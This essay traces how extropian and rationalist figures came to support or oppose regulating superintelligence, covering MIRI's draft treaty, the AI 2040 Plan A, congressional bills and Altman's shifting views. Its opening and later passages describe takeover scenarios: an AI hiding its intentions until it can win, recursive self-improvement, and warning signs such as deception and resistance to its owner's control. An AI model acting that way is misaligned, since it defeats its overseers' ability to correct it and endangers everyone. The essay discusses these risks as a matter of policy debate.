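Yudkowsky still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, but his case no longer depends on one. In the 2026 essay he described two routes to superintelligence. Researchers might find a breakthrough that takes AI directly to a superhuman level, or existing models might become good enough at altering their own design to make a smarter AI, which then makes an even smarter one, "such that the process cascades". His argument depends on the claim that people may get no second attempt on either route. This could be true even if a machine took five years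 to surpass them, if it hid its intentions until it could win.

Yudkowsky has moderated his distrust of government without abandoning it. The supporters of the data-centre moratorium later added a rule against exporting chips to countries without similar laws, and he was amazed that his objection might have influenced them. He wrote that politicians were sometimes "a lot more sensible" than the libertarian writing he had read decades earlier had led him to expect. This view is much more favourable than his 2003 remark that Congress could not understand how little it knew. But in 2023 he did not expect governments to adopt his plan, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

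### Libertarian arguments for a ban

Yudkowsky did not become a general supporter of regulation. In his notes to the TIME article he called laws that block new housing wrong, and in 2026 he still complained that such laws raise rents. He also still believed that when a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, the matter is normally between them and the company. He thought cities or countries could make their own rules for products that might kill bystanders, but that products that might kill people on the other side of the planet called for a treaty.

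This is what we would expect if his main objection had been that laws on AI would fail. His principles about markets and consent barely changed, and he asked for a new law once he thought that a law might work and that nothing else would. He still uses libertarian language, insisting that law rests on force and defending his treaty on the ground that people can predict that force and avoid it.

Soares (2023) went further in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, deriving a restriction from property rights. He considered someone who wants to take a gamble that might kill everyone. Ordinary liability insurance would be very cheap, because the insurer would never have to pay if everyone died. So he argued that the gambler should pay everybody in advance for accepting the risk, much as a strict libertarian might bill airlines for flying over people's heads.

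A rough calculation shows how severe that rule could be. American agencies value a small reduction in risk at about $10 million per death avoided, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death comes to about $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion for eight billion people. People in poor countries might accept less, but even a tenth of that sum is more than any company could pay. The extropians did not object in principle to making people pay for harm, so they could have made an argument like this in 2000.

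### The book, the draft treaty and the October statement

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented their demand for a worldwide ban to general readers. They compared the necessary controls to those on nuclear weapons. Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5% and Soares above 95%.

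Lee Konstantinou, a literary scholar who did not dismiss the danger, thought the comparison with nuclear weapons made AI look easier to control than it is. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so intelligence does not require a giant data centre. If better methods let dangerous AI run on a few hidden machines, inspectors who count large clusters will miss it. People who think extinction is nearly certain may then accept almost any amount of surveillance to find it.

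MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues completed that November, is meant to deal with this by restricting research as well as computing. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the forbidden total. Their combined speed is 16 times the limit in Hibbard's draft law of 2003.

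The restrictions on research are harder to accept. The drafters would have governments prohibit work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without this ban, the treaty would weaken as methods improved. Data centres are large and belong to a few companies, but a better training method may begin as an idea in one person's notebook. Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring what scientists study, which is much closer to what More feared when he answered Joy.

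The Future of Life Institute asked for less in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement did not call for a pause in ordinary AI work. It also did not specify how to recognise a project that was about to develop superintelligence, which the treaty's numbers are meant to make possible.

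### Plan A

A more detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. Lawfare describes the scenario as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced it. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six writers: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo.

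None of the six took part in the early discussion, but they belong to the community that grew out of it. So does Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the text. His change of mind is instructive because Grace had used one of his posts in 2022 as her main list of reasons not to slow AI down. Alexander (2026) wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that preventing technological progress is historically one of the worst bets a society can make, and that he had spent a year or two in something like despair because AI seemed to require it anyway.

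In the scenario, a wise American president and the Chinese government agree to control AI together. They license the few factories that make advanced chips, find the chips that already exist, and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

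The agreement therefore has a time limit, so the two governments do not halt AI altogether. They raise a common ceiling on its abilities until the mid-2030s, then hold it for about ten years at the level of the best human minds while guarded AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are sure they can trust the AIs, they hand the AIs final control of things like nuclear weapons. This last step resembles Yudkowsky's Sysop of 2001, except that governments run the project for more than a decade beforehand. In the 2001 plan, engineers were to run it and governments had no part.

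Many readers called the plan a global panopticon. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026) compared the plan's rules to those on addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. Ordinary people hardly notice those rules unless they need a prescription. Alexander added that the Trump administration had quietly imposed several checks on chip buyers in January 2026, and that nobody he knew of had called them tyrannical.

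Alexander argued that phones and laptops could stay outside the system. Training one leading model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together, and no government could assemble those in secret. The largest successful training run on scattered machines had reached about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. If consumer computing doubled, governments might have to tax it or require chips that cannot train AI. He admitted that the system would restrict freedom in one real way, by banning the training of new models whose weights anyone can download.

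Bradbury's 1999 argument about basement operations is still the strongest objection to the plan, and the plan's supporters largely accept it. Alexander wrote that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between governments that distrust each other will hold. He and his colleagues think the world has a few decades before that happens and should use that time.

### Three proposals in Congress

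By December 2026 members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating advanced AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive terms |
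|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the community's descendants want. Its limit on the growth of capabilities resembles the rising ceiling in Plan A, and Hibbard had proposed inspectors inside design teams in 2003. But legislators use licences and inspectors for many industries, so these similarities are weak evidence that the drafters borrowed from Plan A or Hibbard. None of the three would forbid superintelligence, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

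The clearest documented line from the early discussion to Congress runs through Sherman, from the hearing of 2003 to his amendment of 2026.

### Altman's changes of position

Sam Altman asked for regulation in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, and again in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. The same month, he and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably require something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

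OpenAI's support weakened as proposals became specific. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans, and argued that the federal government should set such rules. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. Two years earlier he had recommended licensing, a very similar requirement.

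In February 2026 he partly returned to his earlier position, telling a summit in New Delhi that the world urgently needed safeguards and might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That November his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the voluntary limits on pretraining loss.

In 2015 Altman thought American companies could keep their lead under a little regulation, but in 2025 he thought approval requirements would make them lose it. Competition with China had intensified in between, so he may have sincerely changed his mind. He had also come to head a company that needed nobody's approval and stood to lose from delay. Konstantinou observes that AI company leaders have generally called for regulation, while many have resisted actual bills. Altman's record fits that description and does not suggest that political philosophy had much to do with his views on regulation.

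### Those who still refuse

Robin Hanson disputes the danger more than the right of governments to act. The biographical wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes his objection to a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources grows within weeks from weaker than a single person to able to take over the world. Hanson finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and that economic growth will then speed up unevenly. But he considers the degree of unevenness in a local explosion "implausibly extreme", a position he has held almost unchanged since 1998.

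He has nevertheless proposed a legal rule for people who do expect an explosion. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he suggested that the owner of an AI that does harm should pay the damages multiplied by *F* once for each warning sign present, from a list of eight that includes self-improvement, deception and resistance to its owner's control. If *F* is 2 and three signs are present, the owner of an AI that causes $10 million of harm pays $80 million. Developers would have to carry insurance, so insurers would have a reason to watch them.

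Hanson's rule doesn't need a regulator to approve designs, so it appeals to libertarians. It works if dangerous AIs cause smaller accidents first. If the first serious accident kills everyone, no court will be left to award damages, so Soares wanted the payment in advance. He and Hanson have similar views on how to price a risk and disagree mainly about whether there will be warnings.

Max More also kept to his earlier view and opposed a pause in AI development in 2023. He has long defended the proactionary principle, which holds that people should count the harm done by restricting a technology as well as the harm the technology might do. He published two essays in *Extropic Thoughts* in 2025, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. In 1998 he argued that a superintelligence would have to work at the pace of the people and companies around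 it, and the second essay's title suggests that he still expects no sudden break.

John K. Clark, a veteran of the extropians' list, accepted much more of the danger. Clark (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, responded to an article in *Science* that proposed strict limits on advanced AI. He wrote that it would be unrealistic to deny the possibility of human extinction, but he thought that if one nation restricted research, the leading work would move to a country that allowed it. Vinge made the same argument in 1993, and neither he nor Clark considered an agreement between the few countries where the work could go.

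Clark also had a theoretical reason. Nobody knows whether even a simple program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes will ever stop, so he thought nobody could predict how a superintelligent computer would treat people. He concluded that "all we can do is hope for the best". But this unpredictability is equally a reason not to build the computer. His conclusion follows only if nobody can prevent others from building it, so his case depends entirely on the claim that bans fail.

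Ray Kurzweil, who had never been a strict opponent of regulation, declined to sign the pause letter in 2023. He thought its criterion, "more powerful than GPT-4", was too vague to apply. He also worried that those who paused would fall behind those who did not, and he did not want to delay benefits in medicine and energy. He preferred narrower safety measures, as he had for nanotechnology in 2003.

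Peter Thiel's objection is the most political. He had helped fund the Singularity Institute, and according to Konstantinou he was also DeepMind's first major investor, with $2.25 million. By 2025 he was warning that fear of catastrophe could lead to a world government. In lectures in San Francisco that autumn, which the Washington Post reported from recordings, he described the modern Antichrist as "a luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Yudkowsky as an example.

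Thiel does not claim that technology is safe, but he regards a single global state as a danger comparable to the catastrophes it would promise to prevent. He also considers technological stagnation a danger. Libertarians are not alone in worrying about world government, since Bostrom had included a repressive one among the existential risks in 2006. But Thiel gives this worry far more weight than Bostrom did, and it would count against any enforceable treaty, most strongly against one that worked.

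### Politics and the split

Libertarian politics alone does not explain who opposed regulation or a halt. Yudkowsky, Soares, Hanson, More and Thiel all distrust the state in ordinary matters, but only Yudkowsky and Soares called for government action. The two groups differ over how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone, whether it would give any warning, and whether states could stop it. Kurzweil, who accepted regulation of nanotechnology, sided with More.

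These cases are too few and too well known to represent the hundreds of people who once read the extropians' list. They are also consistent with a weaker version of the explanation, in which libertarian politics makes a person demand more evidence before turning to the state. Yudkowsky asked for a law only after concluding that every alternative would almost certainly end in extinction, and someone who believes that will accept a law that is very unlikely to succeed. By contrast, Hughes was asking for moderate rules in 2006, when he thought a disaster was merely possible.
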